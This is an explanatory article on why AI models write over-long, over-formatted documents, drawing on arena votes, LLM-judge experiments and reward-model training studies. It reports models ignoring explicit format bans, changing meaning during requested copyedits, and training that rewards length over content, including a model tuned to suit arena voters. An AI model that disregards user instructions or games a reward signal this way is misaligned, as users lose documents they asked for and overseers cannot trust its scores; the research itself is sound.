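# Why AI-written documents run long, add unrequested sections and ignore length and format instructions, and how to prevent it

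## The failures and the terms needed to describe them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to draft reports, edit letters and shorten long documents. The results often fail to match the request in ways that have little to do with factual accuracy. The text may be too long or too short, include headings and lists nobody wanted, or alter a passage that should have stayed the same. Knowing how a model produces a document helps explain why these failures need separate treatment.

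### How a model writes

A model works in tokens, units of text that are often a whole word and often only part of one. It takes everything so far (the request, plus whatever it has already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, and adds it to the end. The computation then runs again on a text that is one token longer. For a request x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product of single steps:

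p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

The last token, y_T, is a special end mark, which sits in the vocabulary alongside the words and the punctuation. When the software picks it, the answer stops. (Developers also cap the number of tokens, and an answer that hits the cap breaks off wherever it happens to be.)

The length of an answer is therefore the number of steps before the model produces the end mark, and nothing fixes that number in advance. At every step the end mark has some probability, which is tiny in the middle of a sentence and higher after a paragraph that reads like a conclusion. A request for 300 words shifts these probabilities because it is part of the text the model computes from, but no word counter stops the writing at 300. The network receives the position of each token, but the number of tokens per word varies, so the position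 doesn't give an exact word count. A model with access to a programming tool can count the words in a draft as a separate step after writing it.

The probabilities come from training, which usually has three stages. In the first, pretraining, developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. Developers' collections overlap a good deal. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists the web archive Common Crawl, Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow as common sources. The result of pretraining, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer a request.

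Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on requests paired with the kind of answers they want. From these examples the model learns what an answer looks like, including its layout, its style and where it ends. Sun and colleagues trained two versions of one base model, one on answers from Meta's Llama and the other on answers from Google's Gemma. A classifier correctly identified which version had written a text 98.9% of the time.

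The third stage is preference training. People, or models used in their place, compare answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers often train a second model, called the reward model, on those choices to score new answers, and then train the original model to give answers that score highly.

A system prompt is text that a developer puts before the conversation, typically a role and some standing rules. Users often never see it. ChatGPT's custom instructions let users add their own standing rules. A request for a document can therefore reach the model along with instructions that the user didn't write or has forgotten.

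Markdown is a set of plain-text marks that display as formatting. John Gruber published it in 2004, with help from Aaron Swartz, for people who write for the web. A hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading, a hyphen makes a bullet point, and two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. Chat windows convert the marks into formatting, but in many other places the reader sees stray symbols. GitHub, Stack Overflow and Reddit have all used markdown, so pretraining data contains a lot of it, although *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) notes that precise estimates of its share are not public.

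### Four failures

An answer can be the wrong length only relative to a length instruction, an explicit request that may be exact (400 words), a ceiling (at most 400) or a floor (at least 400). The usual measure of the error is length deviation, which is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. If the request is for exactly 400 words, a 500-word answer has a deviation of +25% and a 300-word answer has a deviation of −25%, although the shorter answer would satisfy a ceiling of 400. Freeburg asked a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for ten essays of 1,000 words and got 9,241 words in total, a deviation of about −8%. A total can hide larger deviations in individual essays, because essays that are too long offset those that are too short. An instruction such as "be brief" contains no number, so whether an answer meets it is a matter of judgement.

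Unrequested structure covers headings, lists, bold type, tables and whole sections that the request did not mention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prints two answers to the same question about linear graphs, which are points joined in a single row. One gives a definition, an example with five points and a closing note. The other also gives a definition and an example, then adds properties, a general definition, applications, related concepts and a conclusion, most of them under headings.

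Wikipedia's volunteer editors see a lot of this. Their field guide, *Signs of AI writing*, by Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup, collects formatting habits with a dated example for most of them:

- bold type scattered over key terms, as in a February 2025 edit about leveraged buyouts with five bold phrases in three sentences
- lists in which every item opens with a bold label and a colon
- headings that capitalize every main word, or that contain only further headings
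- small tables whose content would fit in a sentence or two, such as a May 2026 table of a shopping mall's managers

A November 2024 edit about Sundial, a proposed nuclear weapon, has ten numbered headings, ending with "Key Takeaways" and "Questions to Consider". As of October 2026, the editors counted leftover markdown among the most common signs of new AI-generated text on the site, which uses a different markup language.

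WikiProject AI Cleanup describes the list as observations, and the wider Wikipedia community has not reviewed it. Editors record what they catch, so the list doesn't show how often any habit occurs. They also hardly ever see the request behind the pasted text. For example, someone may well have asked for the ten headings in the Sundial article.

Ignoring a format instruction is a clearer failure, because the user did say something about visible structure. In *GPT-4o Markdown Output Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a system prompt that included the lines "Do NOT use markdown. Output must be in plain text only." The user reported that the first reply was mostly free of markdown but later replies were full of it. Rephrasing the ban as a positive instruction made no difference. In *Chatgpt refuses to format responses correctly*, a user had set custom instructions against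 bold type and numbered lists but kept getting both. When reminded, the model apologized and used more bold type in the same reply.

Neither post is dated, but both concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, so they describe an old model. Each is also one person's account of their own bad experiences, with no count of how often the instruction worked.

The first thread also shows that it can be hard to decide whether a model has broken an instruction. The system prompt that banned markdown also asked for "short sentences or bullet points in plain text". A plain-text bullet point usually starts with a hyphen, which is also the markdown for a bullet point, so a reply with hyphens follows one instruction and arguably breaks the other. The prompt itself used headings and hyphenated lists, and another forum member suggested rewriting it as ordinary paragraphs so the model would not have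 that pattern to copy.

Unrequested changes to content can occur when a user asks for a limited edit to an existing text. The model may fix the commas but also drop a date, soften a claim or add a sentence. A changed fact is harder to spot than an extra heading because finding it means comparing the two versions line by line. On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's editors accepted a policy against using language models to create articles, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The policy text, reprinted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), still allows editors to take suggestions for basic copyedits to their own writing, with the caution that models "can go beyond what you ask of them and change the meaning".

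A before-and-after example that WikiProject AI Cleanup uses to illustrate word choice also shows the problem. An article on the Los Angeles Art Association said that Gallery 825 "was purchased in 1958". After an August 2023 edit, the corresponding sentence is smoother but no longer mentions the purchase. Again, nobody outside knows what the editor had asked for, and neither the policy nor the example shows how often this happens.

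### Default style and disobedience

A model's default style is the length and formatting it produces when the request doesn't mention either. A long or bulleted answer to such a request doesn't break any instruction. People who complain that a model "won't stop using lists" may mean that it uses them by default, or that it kept using them after being told to stop. The remedy differs because a plain instruction may be enough to change a default, while repeating an instruction the model has already ignored may achieve little.

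Freeburg measured the two separately. The experiment asked twelve models for a 1,000-word essay on an everyday topic, with no system prompt. In one of the two conditions, the prompt also asked for flowing prose only and ruled out markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text and lists by name. Most models wrote ten essays per condition (Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three). Freeburg counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists per 1,000 words.

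| Model | No format instruction | Told to write prose only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.91 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

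The models' default rates differ widely, and the instruction removes nearly all of the difference. For these models, on this task, the formatting was almost entirely default style. The individual rates are rough. In a separate run with a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Freeburg counted 5 marks in 9,241 words, about 0.5 per 1,000, compared with 1.91 in the main test.

GPT-4o has a count of zero in the table, but both forum complaints are about it. These findings are compatible because Freeburg gave the instruction with a single request, named each forbidden element, and counted only the first reply. The user with the system prompt had little trouble with the first reply either. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o several times under the same name, so the users and Freeburg may have used different versions.

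Qiu and colleagues studied defaults on a much broader set of requests. They took 279 open-ended questions from real conversations, removed any wording about style or format, and collected at least 30 answers to each question from each of 18 models. Two answers to the same question differed in whether they used headings 8% of the time when they came from the same model, and 40% of the time when they came from different models. An 8% rate is what we would expect if a model used headings in either about 96% or about 4% of its answers to a given question. The habit is therefore nearly fixed for each model and question, but it often changes when the user switches models.

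List use was more consistent across models, with 7% disagreement within a model and 16% between models. Length varied a lot. Two answers from the same model differed by 486 characters on average, and answers from two different models by 1,511. Among fifteen of the models, from five families with a release in each year from 2024 to 2026, the gap in list use shrank by about 40% while the gap in length grew by about 32%. Most of the 18 models are small and free to download, and the rest are cheap versions of commercial ones, so the figures may not apply to the largest systems.

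Chat models from 2024 could often be identified by their formatting alone. Sun and colleagues took answers from five of them and replaced all the words with a filler, leaving only the markdown. A classifier trained on the results identified the right model 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o tended to add headings and put key points in bold inside numbered lists, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet often used neither bold nor headings.

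Default style varies from release to release, so that result doesn't show a lasting difference between the two companies. In Freeburg's later count, Claude Sonnet 4 is near the top of the table and GPT-5.4 is at the bottom. The two studies used different prompts, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 on identical prompts is just as large, so a user's experience with last year's model is a poor guide to how this year's will write.

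### Candidate causes

Researchers and users have proposed several explanations for the four failures, and more than one may apply to the same document. Training may reward answers that are longer and more heavily formatted than requested. Models may have poor length awareness, the ability to tell how long their own text is. Instructions may conflict with each other, a system prompt or earlier turns of the conversation, so that the model can't follow them all. A model may also edit by full rewrite, regenerating the whole document when the user wanted a targeted edit to a few named passages, which puts every sentence at risk of change.

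## What user votes say about long and formatted answers

If people tend to choose long and formatted answers, preference training will teach models to write them. Some of the best public evidence about those choices comes from arenas, websites where visitors compare models. A visitor types a request, and two models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation for a few turns, then picks a winner or declares a tie. The site doesn't name the models until after the vote.

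The best-known arena began as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena, and is now called Arena. The French government runs another, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. Both sites turn votes into public rankings, and at least one developer has tuned a model to suit the voters. In an April 2025 statement reprinted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena disclosed that Meta's entry under the name Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

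### Adding style to the ranking

Arenas rank models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each language model a strength, β, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths:

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so two equally strong models have odds of 1. A fitting procedure finds the strengths that best predict all the recorded votes. Arenas usually rescale these strengths so that a 400-point lead means odds of 10.

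In this form, the method credits every win to the model, whether voters liked its facts or its layout. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, added terms for style:

ln(odds that A beats B) = β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical size of that difference across all the votes. The coefficient γ is the change in the log odds when answer A has one more standard deviation of the feature and the rest of the equation stays the same. The percentage change in the odds is e^γ − 1. Each β now measures how much voters prefer a model after allowing for the listed features. It still includes anything the equation leaves out, such as tone, so it isn't a pure measure of skill.

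LMSYS used four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold elements. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter far more next to a 20-token answer than next to a 500-token one. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, or about 28% higher odds of winning a vote per standard deviation. The three formatting coefficients were between 0.019 and 0.031, or 2% to 3% higher odds. When LMSYS left length out, they rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for formatting overlapped with a preference for length. With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

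The method, known as style control, is now routine. In 2026 Arena released its ranking history with and without style control for text, vision, search and document tasks. In an April 2025 analysis, Arena added emoji and emotional tone to the features it controls for, which lowered the customized Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that start with one model and turn into a comparison between two. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so Arena added a term to control for each bias.

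### The Compar:IA votes

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of presentation in an arena. It covers 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. For each vote, Zilinskas, who works at Compar:IA, and colleagues reconstructed the text the voter could see at the time, leaving out hidden reasoning and later turns. The formatting analysis uses 137,113 of the votes and 116 models.

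They fitted models with each formatting feature alone, then with all five together, and then with all five plus length and several measures of language. The table shows the change in the odds of winning for each extra standard deviation of a feature.

| Feature | Alone | Five formatting features together | With length and language added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
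| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |

These effects are modest for any single vote. Between two equally strong models, a 19% rise in the odds raises a 50% chance to 54%, and an 11% rise raises it to 53%.

The estimates shrink from left to right because the features tend to appear together. An answer with many headings is usually long and usually has lists and bold text too. When headings are the only feature in the equation, their estimate also includes the effects of the features that come with them. The last column uses a smaller set of 127,092 votes, but the smaller set doesn't explain the drop in bold. On that same set, adding length and language to the equation lowers the figure for bold from 20.4% to 11.0%.

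The length coefficient also depends on which other variables are in the model. When Zilinskas and colleagues added length to the formatting features, it had the largest coefficient, much as in the 2024 analysis. That coefficient shrank substantially once they added the language measures, some of which overlap with length. One measure that doesn't overlap, the variety of words within any 50-word stretch, was associated with 16.8% higher odds, a stronger association than any formatting feature has in the full model.

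The average for length also combines a strong association among short answers with a much weaker one among long answers. An extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning the vote among answers shorter than the median of 691 tokens, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer answers. Voters seem to penalize answers that are too short much more than they reward extra length in answers that are already long.

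Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the full model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning the vote when the user had written one message before voting, and 3.1% higher odds when the user had written more. For length, the figures were 10.9% and 7.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. People choose whether to continue a conversation, so longer conversations may differ from single-message ones in other ways. Writing and revising a document often takes several turns, but only 11.3% of the votes came from conversations with more than one user message.

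Controlling for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more in the ranking. Gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Style control had similarly large effects on Compar:IA's live ranking, where it is on by default. On 27 July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

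Votes in a third arena also favored long and formatted answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask the user to compare two answers. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These rates are unadjusted, so they partly reflect which models write at length. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without markdown, and it rose from 9th to 5th when Scale AI adjusted the ranking for markdown.

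### Bias or usefulness

One explanation is that appearance sways voters. Comparing two long answers carefully takes effort, and a visitor with nothing at stake may choose the one that looks more thorough. If so, style control removes a bias. The association between bold text and votes is weaker in longer conversations, which fits this explanation because voters then have more to judge by than the look of a single reply.

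The other explanation is that voters are rewarding something useful. A longer answer may cover more of the question or include step-by-step reasoning, which LMSYS says could make an answer both longer and better. Headings and bold text can help a reader find the main points. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Schneider and colleagues, which pooled 103 studies with 12,201 participants and found that cues like these helped people learn from teaching materials. If this explanation is right, style control removes part of a real difference in quality between answers.

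The votes don't show which explanation is right, or how much each contributes, mainly because style and quality vary together. In the French data, models that formatted more also had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Formatting may win votes, or stronger models may happen to format more. The equation accounts for each model's overall strength, but not for whether a model's longer answers are also its more complete ones.

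Style coefficients can be misleading. Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load. Few people enjoy waiting, so the coefficient for loading time probably reflects something else. Scale AI suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but concedes that a factor it didn't measure could be responsible. The coefficients for length and bold text may also reflect something other than a preference for those features.

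Benchmarks that don't use votes offer a partial check on whether voters' taste for formatting is only a bias. If it were, removing its effect should bring an arena ranking closer to those benchmarks. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven of them and found that adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, though every drop was small enough to be due to chance. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability covering 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after adjusting for everything.

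This is weak evidence against the view that formatting preferences are pure bias. The benchmarks covered between 10 and 38 models each, and the Epoch index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, two models that moved a long way in the live ranking. Several of the benchmarks test hard science, mathematics or programming, and a model's score on those is little evidence of whether headings made its explanation easier to read.

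An experiment could separate the two explanations. An arena would show different visitors the same content with and without formatting, chosen at random, and see whether the votes changed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, and in 2026 Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them. (Experiments of this kind are easier to run on LLM judges, which can have a format bias of their own.)

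### What a vote leaves out

Even a perfect experiment of that kind would only show which of two answers people prefer in a chat window. If both answers are twice as long as the voter wanted, one of them still wins. The Compar:IA release doesn't include voters' reasons, so nobody can tell whether someone chose an answer because of its bold text or despite it.

Preferences also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena switched its ranking of search tools back to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In the French data, Zilinskas and colleagues sorted requests into types by keyword, a rough method that left about a third unclassified. Bold text was associated with 34.7% higher odds of winning a vote for summaries and 15.1% higher odds for writing tasks. For translations, the odds were 11.8% lower, although that difference could be chance.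 Writing tasks accounted for about 9% of the votes and summaries for about 2%.

None of the reported task types was editing. Someone who votes for a summary with bold key terms may be skimming it once on a screen. They may want no bold at all in a cover letter, or in a report that has to match a colleague's chapters, so their vote doesn't show how they would want those documents formatted.

Requests for changes are more direct evidence about documents than votes are, because the user says what is wrong with a specific text. *Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) studies whether models can predict these requests. Its test set has 1,136 requests from January to July 2025, each from a different user, drawn from a public collection of English-language conversations with ChatGPT models.

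One of Kikuta's comparisons gives a rough idea of how often people asked for shorter text, though Kikuta did not count these requests directly. Kikuta guessed the same requests for every conversation and checked how many guesses were right. "Make it shorter and more concise" alone matched about 6% of the real requests. Adding two more guesses, one asking for more detail and examples and the other for mistakes to be fixed, raised the total to only 10%. In a separate step, Kikuta used 400 earlier requests to choose the most successful guesses from 45 candidates, and the request for shorter text ranked first.

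The fourth guess in that selection asked for plainer words and simpler sentences, and the fifth asked for a translation into Chinese. Together they raised the share of matched requests from 13% to 17%, so requests only for plainer wording were probably uncommon. Some requests were about format (one printed example reads "no bullet point"), but the study gives no figure for them.

The 6% is probably an undercount of requests to shorten. A guess counted as a match only if it covered everything the user had asked for, so a request to shorten a letter and change its date would not count. Nor would a request to cut one particular paragraph. But the sample includes only people who asked for a change, and those who were happy with the length had no reason to ask for one. People most often wanted code edited, and shortening a program is a different job from shortening a letter.

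The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Voters in the French arena strongly preferred the longer answer only when answers were short, and a person can prefer the longer of two drafts and still want it cut. Neither dataset records both a person's vote and their later edits, so we don't know how often people do both.

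## Experiments on judges, reward models and training

Tests that vary only the presentation of an answer can separate the effects of style and quality, which arena votes can't do. Researchers have run many of these tests on LLM judges, language models that grade or compare answers in place of people. Developers use these judges to rank models and often to choose the preferred answers for preference training, so a judge's length or format bias can carry over into a model trained on its choices.

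The bias in judges' choices would pass to the reward model and then to the model trained on its scores. Researchers have tested each step.

### The same content with and without formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLM judges on 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Each judge saw each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first answer would cancel out. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and +1 means markdown every time.

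| Judge | Bias score for markdown | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs also shown to people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two people | | 57% |

The last row shows Soumik's check on whether markdown is simply easier to read. Two people picked the version they would rather read and use. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Four of the five judges chose markdown far more often than the two people did.

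The check is very small. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 points either way, which is probably too narrow because the 60 verdicts come from two people reading the same 30 pairs. One of the two was Soumik. The top of that range, 70%, is still well below the Gemini and Claude figures but close to Llama's 73%. (Llama chose prose on just 3% of the pairs and declared a tie on the rest, so it leans towards markdown more than the 73% suggests.)

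The preference for markdown depended heavily on the subject of the question. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude showed no preference, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards markdown (+0.25), and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45). Each figure rests on only 20 comparisons, but the pattern makes sense if steps and formulas are easier to follow with some structure, in which case part of the score is not bias.

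Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested one feature at a time. They built 200 pairs of answers for each feature, for example by removing the bold from answers that contained it, and asked which version a judge preferred. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Five of the six open models they tested, most of them reward models, also favored bold, at rates from 77.5% to 99%.

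The exception, Zephyr, chose the answer with bold text only 37.5% of the time. Its training data came from UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 rated answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Zhang and colleagues suggest that formatting affects these narrower ratings less. Chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback are formatted more alike than those in collections where GPT-4 gave one overall preference, but the collections also contain different answers, which may contribute to the difference.

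A larger comparison with people complicates the case against lists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to exaggerate each feature, then rewrote the results into plain versions. Both answers in a pair had therefore been rewritten, so other side effects would roughly cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared the same kinds of pairs.

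The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and for vagueness, they disagreed with the majority on over 50% of pairs. LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose flattering answers 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

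The two human checks seem to disagree. Soumik's readers barely preferred markdown, while the raters in the 2025 study clearly preferred lists. The 2025 study is much larger, but its questions were single sentences, and many of the answers are naturally lists ("The benefits of exercise are…"). Soumik's pairs had headings and bold as well as lists. I'd put more weight on the 2025 result for lists in short factual answers, but neither study tested a letter or a report.

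### Longer answers and added information

Soumik also tested length, using short answers of about 64 words and expanded versions of about 178 words that added no new facts. On the same scale from −1 to +1, where positive scores favour the longer answer, Llama scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. Length bias therefore varies between LLM judges.

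Soumik used a second set of pairs to test whether the judges preferred longer answers when the extra length was useful. The pairs compared complete answers of about 485 words with versions cut to 182, and every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Three of the five judges therefore rewarded both padding and real content.

Changing the judge's instructions can reduce one bias and increase another. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before deciding, Claude's score for markdown fell from +0.68 to +0.49, but GPT-4o's score for length rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

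Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that longer answers win mostly because they carry more information. Their best evidence is a test in which GPT-4 judged its own answer against the same answer pasted three times in a row. The tripled answer lost more often than it won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers prompted to be comprehensive and detailed beat the default ones, which beat concise ones.

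These results rule out a judge that simply counts words. They are weaker evidence that information is the whole explanation, because the study measured information by estimating how unpredictable the text is, and that estimate rises with word count anyway. Readers also don't always want more information, so an extra section in a report can be unwelcome even if it is accurate and relevant. In one example from the study, the question was whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of over 575 words, and the human reader chose a much shorter one.

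### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that scores a chat model by its win rate. The model answers 805 requests, and a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length changes this score. The baseline model scored 50% against itself, as expected, but 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

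Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It starts by fitting an equation to the judge's past verdicts:

ln(odds that the judge picks the model) = θ + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψ × γ

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the request, γ, and how much that difficulty changes the model's advantage, ψ. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over all 805 requests when Δ is set to zero, which removes the length term.

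After the correction, the concise and detailed versions of the baseline scored 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. Open models with preference training lost the most places.

Correcting for length also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase could be chance (p = 0.07). Arena voters favor longer answers too, so the increase doesn't prove that the corrected score measures only quality. It suggests that GPT-4 favored length more than the voters did, because if they had favored it equally, correcting only GPT-4's scores should have lowered the correlation.

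The corrected score can still be gamed by changing the length of a model's answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Dubois and colleagues cut a model's weak answers to a few characters and kept its good ones. The equation then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, and the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the score to 12.2%.

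The larger problem for someone who has asked for 300 words is that the correction treats the baseline's length as the standard, and the baseline was given no length instruction. A high length-controlled win rate is therefore not evidence that a model follows length instructions.

### How a reward model picks up a habit

Developers fit a reward model with the same Bradley-Terry formula used for arena rankings, but they score each answer instead of each model. The data record only which answer won. If winning answers tend to be longer, scoring longer answers higher improves the reward model's predictions, whatever the reason those answers were chosen.

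*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the preference for longer answers in three datasets: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from the Stack Exchange sites (Stack), and conversations with machine-generated preferences (RLCD). Always picking the longer answer would have matched 56%, 60% and 63% of the choices in the data, so the data favoured length only slightly. The preference was much stronger in the reward models trained on this data. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

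To find out why reward models favor longer answers, Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' predictions on each training pair over several passes through the data. Their confidence stayed low on most pairs. It was high mainly where the longer answer was preferred, and most of the high-confidence mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred. The models relied mostly on length because it is easier to detect than accuracy.

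Very little data can give a reward model a format bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all bold text and lists from a set of 71,600 preference pairs and trained a reward model on it. The model preferred a list in 51% of test pairs, which is almost no bias. They then added about 500 pairs, or 0.7% of the total, in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. This raised the preference for lists to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

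The added pairs were as pure an example of the bias as possible. Ordinary data are messier but can lean the same way. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list, the answer with the list won 65.5% of the time.

### What training does with the scores

Singhal and colleagues then trained models on these scores using proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard method at the time. A penalty discouraged the models from changing too much during training. Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

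To measure how much of the higher reward came from length, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. Gains within a band can't be due to length. These gains made up 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Length therefore explains most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD and about half on Stack, where answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow. The 2% figure is unreliable because WebGPT answers from before and after training rarely fell in the same band. It rose to 15% in a run with a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

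Their best-known experiment replaced the reward model with the formula 1 − |length / L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens and does not depend on the answer's content. They set L between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the data. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the starting model, as judged by OpenAI models simulating human preferences.

| Data | Learned reward model | Reward for length only | Longest of eight answers, no training |
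| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

A reward for length alone did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges' bias toward length may be one reason. That bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers produced longer text on WebGPT and RLCD than training with the length reward did, but won far less often. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model ruled out repetition and padding, so the model could only write longer answers by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, the win rate on RLCD fell to 51%.

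These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from early 2023 and are now dated. Later work confirms the direction of the effect but revises its size. Hu and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of answers instead of on scores. DPO raised the win rate at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The gain shrank but didn't disappear when they compared answers of similar length, so length explained only part of it.

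The length bias of reward models may also have weakened. In the 2025 tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time, a mild preference compared with the one for lists. None of these studies repeats the 2023 breakdown on a large commercial model, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of a current assistant's length comes from this bias.

Zhang and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for formatting. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of 59,000 requests, used a reward model to pick the best and worst of each five, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Bold text and lists became more common with all four reward models, including the one whose training data contained neither. Bold text increased most with the reward model trained on extra examples of it.

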